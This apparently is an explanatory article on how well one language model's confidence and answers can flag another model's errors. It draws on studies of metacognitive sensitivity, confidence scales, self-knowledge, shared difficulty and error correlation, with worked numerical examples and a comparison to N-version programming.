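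A high AUROC is useful for filtering outputs by confidence, even if it comes from an easy task. Efficiency, meaning how well the reviewer uses its evidence, matters when the tasks change. A reviewer whose AUROC is high because the test was easy will lose much of that advantage on harder material, even if its efficiency stays the same.

### Measurements on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured efficiency in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer.

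Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings contained much, but not all, of the available information. DeepSeek's efficiency was 0.16 lower than GPT-5's and 0.20 lower than Mistral's on the positive-or-negative task, and 0.21 lower than GPT-5's on the speech-or-writing task.

The results also show how AUROC can mislead. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, efficiency didn't differ significantly between tasks, but AUROC did, and it rose and fell with d′. Across all combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. In one comparison, Mistral on speech and writing had a higher efficiency but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. AUROC alone would suggest that DeepSeek was better at monitoring itself, when it mainly had an easier task.

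In a separate experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became less willing to give the risky answer in every task. The other two models usually did the same, though some of their shifts were small or not significant. In most comparisons d′ hardly changed, but on the deleted-word task GPT-5's d′ differed by up to 41% between instructions. An operator may thus be able to move a reviewer's criterion by describing the consequences of a missed error, but would then have to remeasure the catch rate and false-alarm rate.

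### Open-ended questions

These definitions assume a choice between two answers. An open question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't offer that choice, so there is no separate d′ to compare with the model's confidence. Some researchers instead treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model does.

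Cacioli instead uses a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence score, and I(correct; confidence) is how much the score reduces that uncertainty. A ratio I(correct; confidence) / H(correct) of 0.3 means the score removes 30% of the uncertainty.

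He applied this to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows the results for 5,000 TriviaQA questions at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Metacognitive information | AUROC |
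|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

Gemma was the most accurate model, but its confidence was the least informative about which answers were right. If a user keeps only the most confident half of each model's answers, Gemma's accuracy rises from 62.7% to 80.1%, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rises from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is higher than Gemma's.

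Sensitivity also varied by subject and was lowest on science and technology for all four models. Gemma scored 0.079 there, compared with 0.275 on popular culture and entertainment. A confidence check can therefore help very little on one subject even when the average score across subjects is much higher.

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper claimed that less accurate models had more informative confidence. He withdrew the claim after finding that his automatic scorer often failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. By human judgement, the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information is −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on a second set of questions, but four models are too few to establish a trend either way. Even after correction, 18.4% of the answers the scorer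 rejects are right.

In Cacioli's current results, metacognitive information ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC does. An early version of his paper found that AUROC and metacognitive efficiency rank models in opposite orders, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats that finding. The early version calculated efficiency as meta-d′ / d′, a method Cacioli now rejects for open-ended questions.

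### The confidence scale

Stated confidence also depends on the numbers a prompt allows. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

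A cut-off can't separate answers that have the same rating, so clustering limits its usefulness. Gemini rated 68.4% of its answers 100, and Dai and Wang report that 79% of these were right. If so, even the strictest cut-off would accept a set of answers of which 21% were wrong. The 79% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, however. Gemini's overall accuracy was 78%, so its most confident answers would have been barely more accurate than average, yet Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79.

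Dai and Wang then added a seventh model and changed the confidence scale. All seven models had a higher meta-d′ on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and all did worst on a scale from 0 to 5. The 0–20 scale raised meta-d′ modestly, from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3-30B. A scale from 60 to 100 had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-5.2's meta-d′ to 1.38. Models bunched their ratings even more closely near the top of that scale instead of spreading them over the narrower range.

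Dai and Wang's efficiency ratios, from 0.62 to 0.92 on the standard scale, are not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean, because Dai and Wang calculate d′ in the way that Cacioli rejects. Comparing the same model on different scales is safer. A team that relies on stated confidence could test a 0–20 scale with little effort, and should check how many different values its reviewer uses.

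### Can training improve sensitivity?

Recalibration adjusts only the scores, whereas training changes the model and could improve the ranking too. One approach is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. Developers can reduce the reward by the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average squared gap is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better.

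The Brier score depends on both calibration and sensitivity. For the two invented reviewers, it is 0.160 for A and 0.169 for B. Recalibrating B lowers its score to 0.108, after which only better sensitivity or more accurate verdicts can lower it further. An improved Brier score after training therefore doesn't prove that sensitivity improved, because the training may only have corrected overconfidence. Comparing AUROC before and after training would show whether sensitivity improved.

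Post-training is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Liu and colleagues conclude that its effect on metacognition is not yet well established. They report that reinforcement learning with an extra reward for metacognitive accuracy made models express their internal uncertainty more faithfully, meaning that what the models stated more closely matched their internal signals. A model can still faithfully report high confidence in a wrong answer.

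Cacioli tested a base Llama model and the version of it trained to follow instructions. The base model's confidence was more informative on TriviaQA (0.300 against 0.263) and slightly less informative on the second set of questions (0.145 against 0.157). The largest difference in any subject was in science and technology, where the base model scored 0.256 and the instruction-trained one 0.140. One pair of models is too few to show that instruction training makes confidence less informative.

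Training for better reasoning may not help either. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Sha and others in which long reasoning improved performance but made self-assessment less accurate. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones also reduced the small models' sensitivity. But all these experiments used tasks that involved manipulating digits.

### When a less accurate adviser is better

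Li and Steyvers worked out how much an adviser's sensitivity helps a decision-maker who has their own answer. The decision-maker is right with a fixed probability c (not the catch rate here). The adviser is right with probability θ and gives a confidence score with each answer. The decision-maker adopts the adviser's answer when the score is high enough and otherwise keeps their own.

The adviser's confidence, converted to log-odds, follows one normal distribution when the adviser is right and another when it is wrong. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d. It measures the adviser's metacognitive sensitivity, whereas d′ measures performance on the task. The corresponding AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x.

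The best point at which to switch is where the adviser's chance of being right equals c. Let s be the position of a score relative to the midpoint between the two averages, in standard deviations. Under these assumptions the log-odds that the adviser is right are logit(θ) + ds, where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)]. Setting this equal to logit(c) gives s = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d. The average for right answers is d/2 above the midpoint, so the switch-point lies at

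r = [logit(c) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2

relative to that average, and at r + d relative to the average for wrong answers. The joint accuracy is then

c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)].

The expression in the first square brackets is the share of cases in which the adviser's confidence is too low to justify switching. In these cases, the decision-maker keeps their own answer and is right with probability c. The last term covers the cases in which the adviser is confident enough and also right.

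In *Beyond Accuracy*, the decision-maker is a person and the adviser is an AI. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same model, state that the model also applies when both are AIs. Treating the decision-maker as the producer and the adviser as the reviewer is an adaptation that changes the reviewer's job. The reviewer answers the question itself instead of flagging the producer's answer, and the system substitutes the reviewer's answer when the reviewer is confident enough. The rule also ignores whether the two answers agree, which would be useful evidence in practice.

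Suppose the producer is right 70% of the time and there is a choice of two reviewers.

| Reviewer's accuracy (θ) | d | AUROC | Reviewer's answers adopted, per 1,000 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.92 | 574 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 731 | 0.77 |

The first reviewer is less accurate than the producer, yet it raises accuracy by 13 percentage points. The system adopts the reviewer's answer in 574 cases, and 528 of those answers are right. It keeps the producer's answer in the other 426 cases, and 298 of those are right. The second reviewer is more accurate overall, but its confidence is a poor guide to when to adopt its answer. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. It can't occur when the producer is only guessing, because the best policy then is always to adopt the reviewer's answer, so the final accuracy depends only on the reviewer's.

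### The experiment with 110 people

Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds, picked the most common of four colours, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence and could change their own. Each person did 100 trials with one of five AI advisers. The researchers had set each adviser's accuracy and sensitivity in advance.

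The last column below applies the formula, using each group's accuracy before advice as c.

| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

With the adviser's accuracy fixed at 0.66, people did better as its sensitivity rose. The adviser with an accuracy of 0.55 helped more than the more accurate advisers with AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, and each difference was statistically significant. The formula's predictions are close to the observed results, although it assumes that people know exactly how reliable each confidence score is. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how far to trust the adviser. A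 system that relies on a reviewer's confidence with no other check gets no such feedback.

In *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, Trinh, Pham and colleagues use meta-d′, a measure of sensitivity, to learn which of several models to trust for a given task. They report higher accuracy than the individual models achieved.

### When both find the same cases hard

The formula uses the same c whether the adviser is confident or not. Li and Steyvers also give a version in which the decision-maker's reliability varies from case to case, but independently of the adviser's confidence. If the reviewer is unsure because a question is hard, the producer is probably less reliable on it too, yet the system keeps the producer's answer in those cases.

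The dot experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem. Every trial had 150 dots of one colour and 100 of each of the others, so little would make some trials harder than others for both the person and the adviser.

The conference paper offers a more realistic test, with 4,000 pairings of a person and an image classifier on distorted photographs. Across the pairs, predicted and actual joint accuracy had a correlation of 0.92. This shows that the formula can be used to distinguish good pairs from bad ones, but it could still overestimate the benefit of sensitivity, and it seems to have done so. In Li and Steyvers's regressions, the effect of the classifier's sensitivity on joint accuracy was 0.15 in the formula's predictions but 0.07 in the data. Shared difficulty is one possible reason, but the formula's other simplifying assumptions could also explain the gap.

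We can calculate the size of the problem for the reviewer with an accuracy of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.92. The producer's overall accuracy is still 70%, but it now depends on whether the reviewer's own answer is right. For simplicity, we assume that the reviewer's confidence gives no further information about whether the producer is right.

| Producer's accuracy when the reviewer is right | Producer's accuracy when the reviewer is wrong | Producer's accuracy in the 426 cases it keeps | Joint accuracy |
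|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.83 |
| 86% | 40% | 53% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 14% | 39% | 0.69 |

In the middle row, the gain over the producer alone shrinks from 13 percentage points to 5. Moving the switch-point to its new best position recovers less than 0.1 of a point. In the bottom row, the reviewer is wrong on every question that the producer gets wrong, so switching cannot correct an error and occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Joint accuracy is therefore slightly below the producer's 70%.

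All three rows use the same reviewer, with the same accuracy, calibration and sensitivity. They differ only in how correlated the two models' errors are, which can't be measured by testing the reviewer alone.

The system could instead escalate the 426 cases in which the reviewer is unsure. The remaining 574 answers would be the reviewer's own and wouldn't depend on the producer, so about 8% of them would be wrong in every row. But the producer's work would then contribute nothing to the accepted answers, and the system would have to escalate 43% of all cases.

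## Whether a model's self-knowledge extends to another model's errors

Some reviewers are good at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones. Their confidence can indicate when the producer is likely to be wrong only if the same items are hard for both models. Otherwise, a reviewer's low confidence suggests that it would get the item wrong itself, which isn't evidence about the output under review.

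### The missing premise

Suppose the reviewer answers each question without seeing the producer's output, and the system flags the output whenever the reviewer doubts its own answer. Let a be the rate at which it doubts its wrong answers, and b the rate at which it doubts its right ones. The gap a − b is a simple measure of self-knowledge. As before, s is the share of the producer's errors that are shared errors. Let t be the share of the producer's correct outputs on which the reviewer's own answer would be wrong. If the reviewer's doubt depends only on whether its own answer is right, then

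catch rate = sa + (1 − s)b,

false-alarm rate = ta + (1 − t)b,

catch rate − false-alarm rate = (s − t)(a − b).

Flagging lowers residual error only if this difference is positive. Self-knowledge provides the factor a − b, but the argument still lacks the premise that s is larger than t, meaning that the reviewer fails more often where the producer fails than where the producer succeeds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the producer made 200 errors and 120 of them were shared, so s = 0.6. Suppose the reviewer would also be wrong on 160 of the 800 items the producer got right (t = 0.2), and that it has low confidence in 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The system then flags 46% of the producer's errors and 22% of its correct outputs, and residual error falls from 20% to 14.8%. Now suppose the reviewer's self-knowledge is the same, but its 280 wrong answers are spread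 evenly over the producer's right and wrong outputs. The system then flags 26.8% of both, and residual error stays at 20%.

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model's uncertainty predicts failures by other models. Eight open models answered 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. For each model, the researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. One measure of uncertainty was how often a model's answers disagreed when the problem was reworded in seven ways, for example by reordering its premises or translating it into Chinese. This measure's rank correlation with difficulty was 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on the other, averaged over the four models for which it was available. The average entropy of the model's tokens had much weaker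 correlations, 0.26 and 0.24.

The premise therefore holds to a degree, at least on these problems. In tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and deductive reasoning, harder questions also tended to get less consistent answers when reworded. But a reviewer usually judges one producer, and it is harder to predict whether a single model will fail than what share of seven will. The overlap also depends on the material. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one mathematics collection and 0.52 on the other.

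### Privileged self-knowledge

A model has *privileged self-knowledge* about its correctness if its internal state helps predict whether it will be right, beyond what an outside observer can predict from the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a model's activations into public and private parts. The public part covers features that any model can pick up from the question, such as the question's subject. The private part covers what happens inside this particular model, such as whether it retrieved the fact from memory.

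If a reviewer's doubt reflects only how hard a question looks, it may apply to the producer almost as well as to the reviewer, but if it reflects a gap in the reviewer's own memory, it is relevant only when the producer has the same gap. A lack of privileged self-knowledge would therefore make one model's confidence easier to use for checking another, even though it would count against the idea that models can introspect.

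### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict the correctness of its own answers better than another model can. They used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which are similar in size but come from different developers. Both models answered MMLU questions in free text, and a separate model with access to the answer key graded the answers. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model to predict whether Qwen's answers were correct and whether Llama's were, using close to 10,000 graded examples for each target model.

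In one version, the predictor saw both the question and the answer, and Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. A predictor that knows the right answer can check whether either model's response contains it.

In the other version, the predictor was given only the question, so being able to answer it correctly helped much less. The two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's correctness, and the same was true for Llama's, so neither had a clear advantage in predicting its own. Tests without training and with other model families gave similar results.

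For the question-only version, Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. A predictor that always predicted "correct" would score about 78% on Llama's answers, because Llama gets that many right. The similar accuracies are consistent with a lack of privileged self-knowledge, but they would also occur if both models had learned very little about which questions would be answered incorrectly.

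Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict correctness from the graded answers of eight models, and compared it with versions trained only on the target model's answers. Using all eight models raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.890 for predicting Llama3.1-8B's correctness, and from 0.811 to 0.865 for Gemma3-27B's. Other models' successes and failures evidently contained useful information about the target, though some of the gain may come from having about eight times as many examples. The predictor also saw the answers, so it could learn to check them as well. It transferred less well to new datasets than to new models.

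### Questions on which the models differ

Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests on ordinary question sets can hide privileged self-knowledge. They studied three models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on five datasets. Three of these, Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, test factual knowledge, and the models had to answer from memory. The other two, MATH and GSM1K, test mathematical reasoning.

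The researchers took each model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. One classifier used the target's own activations, and each of the others used a different model's activations on the same question. All the classifiers used the same record of the target's right and wrong answers as training labels. If the target has privileged self-knowledge, the classifier that uses its own activations should have a higher AUROC than the best of the others.

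On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage in predicting whether its answers were correct. In mathematics, the other models' activations predicted this equally well. On factual questions, the same was true for two of the three models. Gemma's own activations were slightly better at predicting Gemma's correctness, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other two models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma represents questions more informatively, not that it has special knowledge of itself.

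Qwen and Llama were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Qwen's activations contained only information about whether Qwen itself would succeed, a classifier could still use them to predict Llama's result correctly on about 80% of the factual questions. It could therefore do well on Llama using information that is private to Qwen, so equal scores on the full set don't show that private information is absent.

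Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same classifiers only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Because Qwen's success on these questions means Llama's failure, Qwen's private information about its own success always leads to the wrong prediction for Llama. The classifiers had been trained on the full range of questions. If trained only on the disagreements, they could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

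The target's own activations now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage closed about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. In a version of the analysis that added a larger fourth model, Qwen3-32B, the average differences for the original three models were between 0.015 and 0.034. There was still no advantage in mathematics.

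These differences are small, and the underlying scores are low. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply that the classifier using Gemma's own activations scored about 0.75 on all questions and 0.53 on the disagreements. The best classifier using another model's activations scored about 0.73 on all questions and 0.50 on the disagreements, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. So Gemma has some private information about whether it will recall a fact, but that information alone would be a poor basis for deciding which answers to accept. Part of the gap may also come from the other model's private information misleading its classifier, but that would also require models to have information specific to themselves.

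For a reviewer, the fall from 0.73 to 0.50 matters more than the gap of 0.03. Whenever the producer makes an error that the reviewer would have avoided, the two models disagree in this way. On those items, one model's state gave almost no indication of whether the other would be right, even after training on the other model's results. The reviewer's low confidence helps predict the producer's errors mainly because the two models usually fail on the same items.

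A plausible explanation for the difference between facts and mathematics is that a model's ability to recall a fact depends on what it happened to learn, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem's structure. The results for different layers, the successive stages of processing inside a model, fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive from around the tenth to fifteenth layer, which is consistent with the gradual retrieval of a memory. On MATH it fluctuated around zero throughout, and on GSM1K it was mostly negative. But GSM1K has only about 1,000 questions, and each pair of models disagreed on just 142 to 216 of them.

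Much of what the classifiers detected was familiarity with a topic. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the target's activations kept about three-quarters of their predictive power above guessing on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH, about half on Mintaka, and none on GSM1K. A reviewer model's unfamiliarity with a topic may therefore help predict another model's errors, as long as the topic is unfamiliar to that model too.

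These experiments measure what a classifier can extract from a model's activations, and the model's stated confidence may not use all of that information. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier using a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. Training a reviewer to report what it already represents could make its doubt more accurate, but it would still be reporting information about itself.

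### Stated confidence in larger models

The three main models in *Masked by Consensus* are small. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models from several developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model, yes or no, whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared its replies with its actual results.

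On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which items were hard and differed mainly in how hard an item had to be before they reported that they couldn't answer it. Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs. When one model reported that it could answer and the other reported that it couldn't, the confident model was hardly more likely to succeed. On a version of SQuAD without its reading passages, the correlation between two models' difference in confidence and their difference in performance was 0.04. This correlation disappeared when only models of similar accuracy were compared.

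The relationship remained only on a set of mathematics problems. When asked whether they could solve one of these problems, many of the reasoning models started solving it, so their confidence, though useful, reflected an attempt at the answer rather than a judgement of difficulty made in advance.

Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models per benchmark the same question 20 times. In six of seven cases, the average of all 20 models' replies predicted a model's correctness better than its own repeated replies did, and in the seventh the two were almost equal. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 with the group average and 0.62 with the model's own replies. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual replies, so these results don't show that any single reviewing model would have done as well.

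The models' shared sense of difficulty was least reliable on questions where the models differed. On SQuAD, the correlation between their shared confidence and shared performance was 0.59 over all questions. It fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all models succeeded, failed, or gave the same reply about their confidence. A reviewing model's doubt may therefore identify questions that almost every model gets wrong but miss many that the particular model it is checking gets wrong.

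Track records have the same limit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, estimate a model's chance of success from how often it was right on similar past tasks where it had stated similar confidence. Using another model's record usually gave well-calibrated estimates with slightly lower accuracy, but it failed where the two models' errors differed.

### Knowledge of behaviour is a different matter

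Several experiments have tested whether models can predict or explain what they will do. The results are mixed and have limited relevance here, because predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it is correct. A model could predict that it will answer "1942" without knowing that the right year is 1941.

The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 18 models made decisions, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained them. Another model then used the explanation to predict what the first would decide in a slightly different case. The study also compared models' own explanations with those from models in other families that had made the same decision, using the three strongest models from each of five families. The models' own explanations closed 30% to 36% of the gap to perfect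 prediction, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the other models' explanations did.

That advantage need not come from introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. They compared what 21 open models said about sentences and words with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences and words. One model's statements matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, and the match within a single model was no better than this similarity would predict. Mayne and colleagues used outside explainers from different families, so their test doesn't rule out similarity as the source of the advantage.

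*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found no advantage for self-prediction across nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated at only 0.24 with what they did. When the same models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage when it compared a model trained to predict its own behaviour with a different model trained on the same data.

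One of Blandfort and Pawar's tests does concern correctness, since it measures how accuracy varies between subjects. Only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models. That left almost nothing model-specific to know, so the lack of an advantage on this test is weak evidence about introspection. The overlap does support the premise that difficulty is shared between models, but only for whole subjects, not individual questions.

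### Shared difficulty and independent knowledge

A reviewer can find the producer's errors through *shared difficulty* or through *independent knowledge*. Suppose neither model has learned the date of an obscure treaty, so both would guess if asked. The reviewer's guess is of little use as a correction, but its doubt is a good reason to flag the producer's answer, because what makes the question hard is the same for both models.

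On the question about the Second World War, by contrast, the reviewer is rightly confident in its own answer, so its confidence level doesn't reveal the other model's error. The system has to compare the two models' answers to find it.

The table shows both methods applied to the 1,000 outputs from the start of the section, assuming that each question has one right answer and that the two models give different wrong answers to 30% of the questions they both get wrong.

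| Producer's output | Reviewer's own answer | Number | Flagged by doubt | Flagged by comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 112 | 160 |
| Right | Right | 640 | 64 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 268 | 276 |

The two methods flag almost the same number of outputs but catch different errors. Doubt flags 70% of shared errors (u = a = 0.7) but only 10% of the errors the reviewer would have avoided (k = b = 0.1). Comparing answers flags all the errors the reviewer would have avoided (k = 1) but only 30% of shared errors (u = 0.3). Residual error is 14.8% with doubt and 11.6% with comparison.

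Better self-knowledge can't help a reviewer catch, through doubt, the errors that only the producer makes, because it raises u but lowers k. A reviewer with perfect self-knowledge would doubt all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, giving u = 1 and k = 0. It would flag all 120 shared errors but miss all 80 errors that only the producer made, leaving a residual error of 11.1% among the accepted outputs.

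In Gorbett and Jana's MMLU tests, comparing the two models' answers also worked better than using the reviewer's uncertainty. However, they tested the comparison only with reviewers that were clearly more accurate than the model being checked, and such reviewers have more independent knowledge to apply.

The methods are less strictly separated in practice than in the table. When Bao and colleagues looked only at problems that a model had solved, its inconsistency under rewording still correlated with difficulty, at 0.55 on one collection and 0.42 on the other. In one case, Qwen3-8B solved an equation with complex numbers that 75% of the models got wrong, but it answered only two of seven rewordings correctly. A reviewer this uncertain would sometimes flag an error even when its own answer was right, so k would be higher than the simple model predicts.

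A mismatch between the reviewer's answer and the producer's is a much clearer sign of error when the answers are short, because two programs or reports can differ and both be right. A reviewer that can answer a question may not use that ability when it judges another model's answer directly. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the mix of right and wrong answers under review influenced the judgements more than whether the judging model could answer the questions itself. To get the full benefit of the reviewer's independent knowledge, a system may have to make the reviewer produce its own answer before it sees the producer's.

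Because the methods catch different errors, a system can flag an output when either method does. In the example, this catches all 80 errors that only the producer makes and at least 84 of the 120 shared ones. Residual error is at most 5.9%, but the system also flags 28% of the correct outputs. The calculation assumes that the reviewer doubts its wrong answers equally often whether or not the producer is also wrong. That assumption can fail when both models have learned the same misconception, and both methods may then miss the error.

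## When both models make the same mistake

An error can get past both a comparison of the models' answers and a check of the reviewer's confidence. How often this happens depends on how often the models fail on the same items, how often they then give the same wrong answer, and how often the reviewer is confident in that answer.

### Same item, same answer, same confidence

In the example of 1,000 outputs, both models were wrong on 120. They gave different wrong answers on 36 of these, so comparing answers exposed those errors. They gave the same wrong answer on the other 84, which a comparison can't detect. Low confidence from the reviewer may still reveal some of those 84 errors, for instance when both models guess the most familiar name but the reviewer's confidence in its guess is low.

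| When both models are wrong | Comparing answers | Reviewer's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers, reviewer unsure | Flags | Flags |
| Different answers, reviewer confident | Flags | Misses |
| Same answer, reviewer unsure | Misses | Flags |
| Same answer, reviewer confident | Misses | Misses |

The example assumed that the reviewer has low confidence in 70% of its wrong answers. If that holds for the 84 matching wrong answers, about 25 errors pass both checks and 4.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. But the reviewer is probably more confident in a widely repeated falsehood than in a guess. If it had low confidence in only 30% of the 84, about 59 errors would pass and 9.3% of the accepted outputs would be wrong.

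### Error correlation

Two models will sometimes fail on the same item by chance. Let a now stand for the producer's error rate and b for the reviewer's. If their errors are unrelated, both models are wrong on a share ab of the items. *Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how far the real overlap departs from this. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of scores, one per model, in which each item counts as 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. Then

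share of items both get wrong = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)].

Dividing this by a gives s, the fraction of the producer's errors that are shared. When each model is wrong on 20% of items and ρ is 0, both are wrong on 4% of items and s is 20%. If ρ is 0.5 instead, both are wrong on 12% and s is 60%. In the example of 1,000 outputs, where the reviewer is wrong on 28% of items, ρ is about 0.36.

Error correlation also determines whether the reviewer's doubt is of any use, because it sets the gap between s and t, the share of the producer's correct outputs on which the reviewer would be wrong:

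s − t = ρ√[b(1 − b) / (a(1 − a))],

which is simply ρ when the two models are equally accurate. A high ρ makes doubt informative, but it also means that the reviewer knows little that the producer doesn't.

The fraction of the producer's errors that the reviewer shares also depends on the reviewer's own error rate. If the producer errs on 20% of items and the reviewer on 5%, the reviewer can share at most a quarter of the producer's errors, however strongly their errors correlate. A reviewer that errs on 60% of items will share 60% of the producer's errors even if their errors are uncorrelated.

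### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions side by side and takes the majority output. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that condition in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment.

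Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. Some inputs are harder than others for anyone who works from the same specification, so two programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate.

Suppose that 80% of items are easy and 20% are hard, and that each model has a 5% chance of failing on an easy item and an 80% chance of failing on a hard one. Suppose also that, on any given item, one model's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Each model then fails on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 20%, of items. Both fail on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, of items, compared with 4% if their errors were uncorrelated across items. When one model fails, the other therefore also fails 65% of the time (s), and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.56. In general, for two such models, the chance that both fail is the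 square of the average failure chance plus the variance of the failure chance across items, so any variation in difficulty produces correlated errors.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists three causes of shared failures that Knight and Leveson's work pointed to: shared readings of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and overlapping patterns of reasoning. All three have counterparts in language models, and these models also learn from much of the same text.

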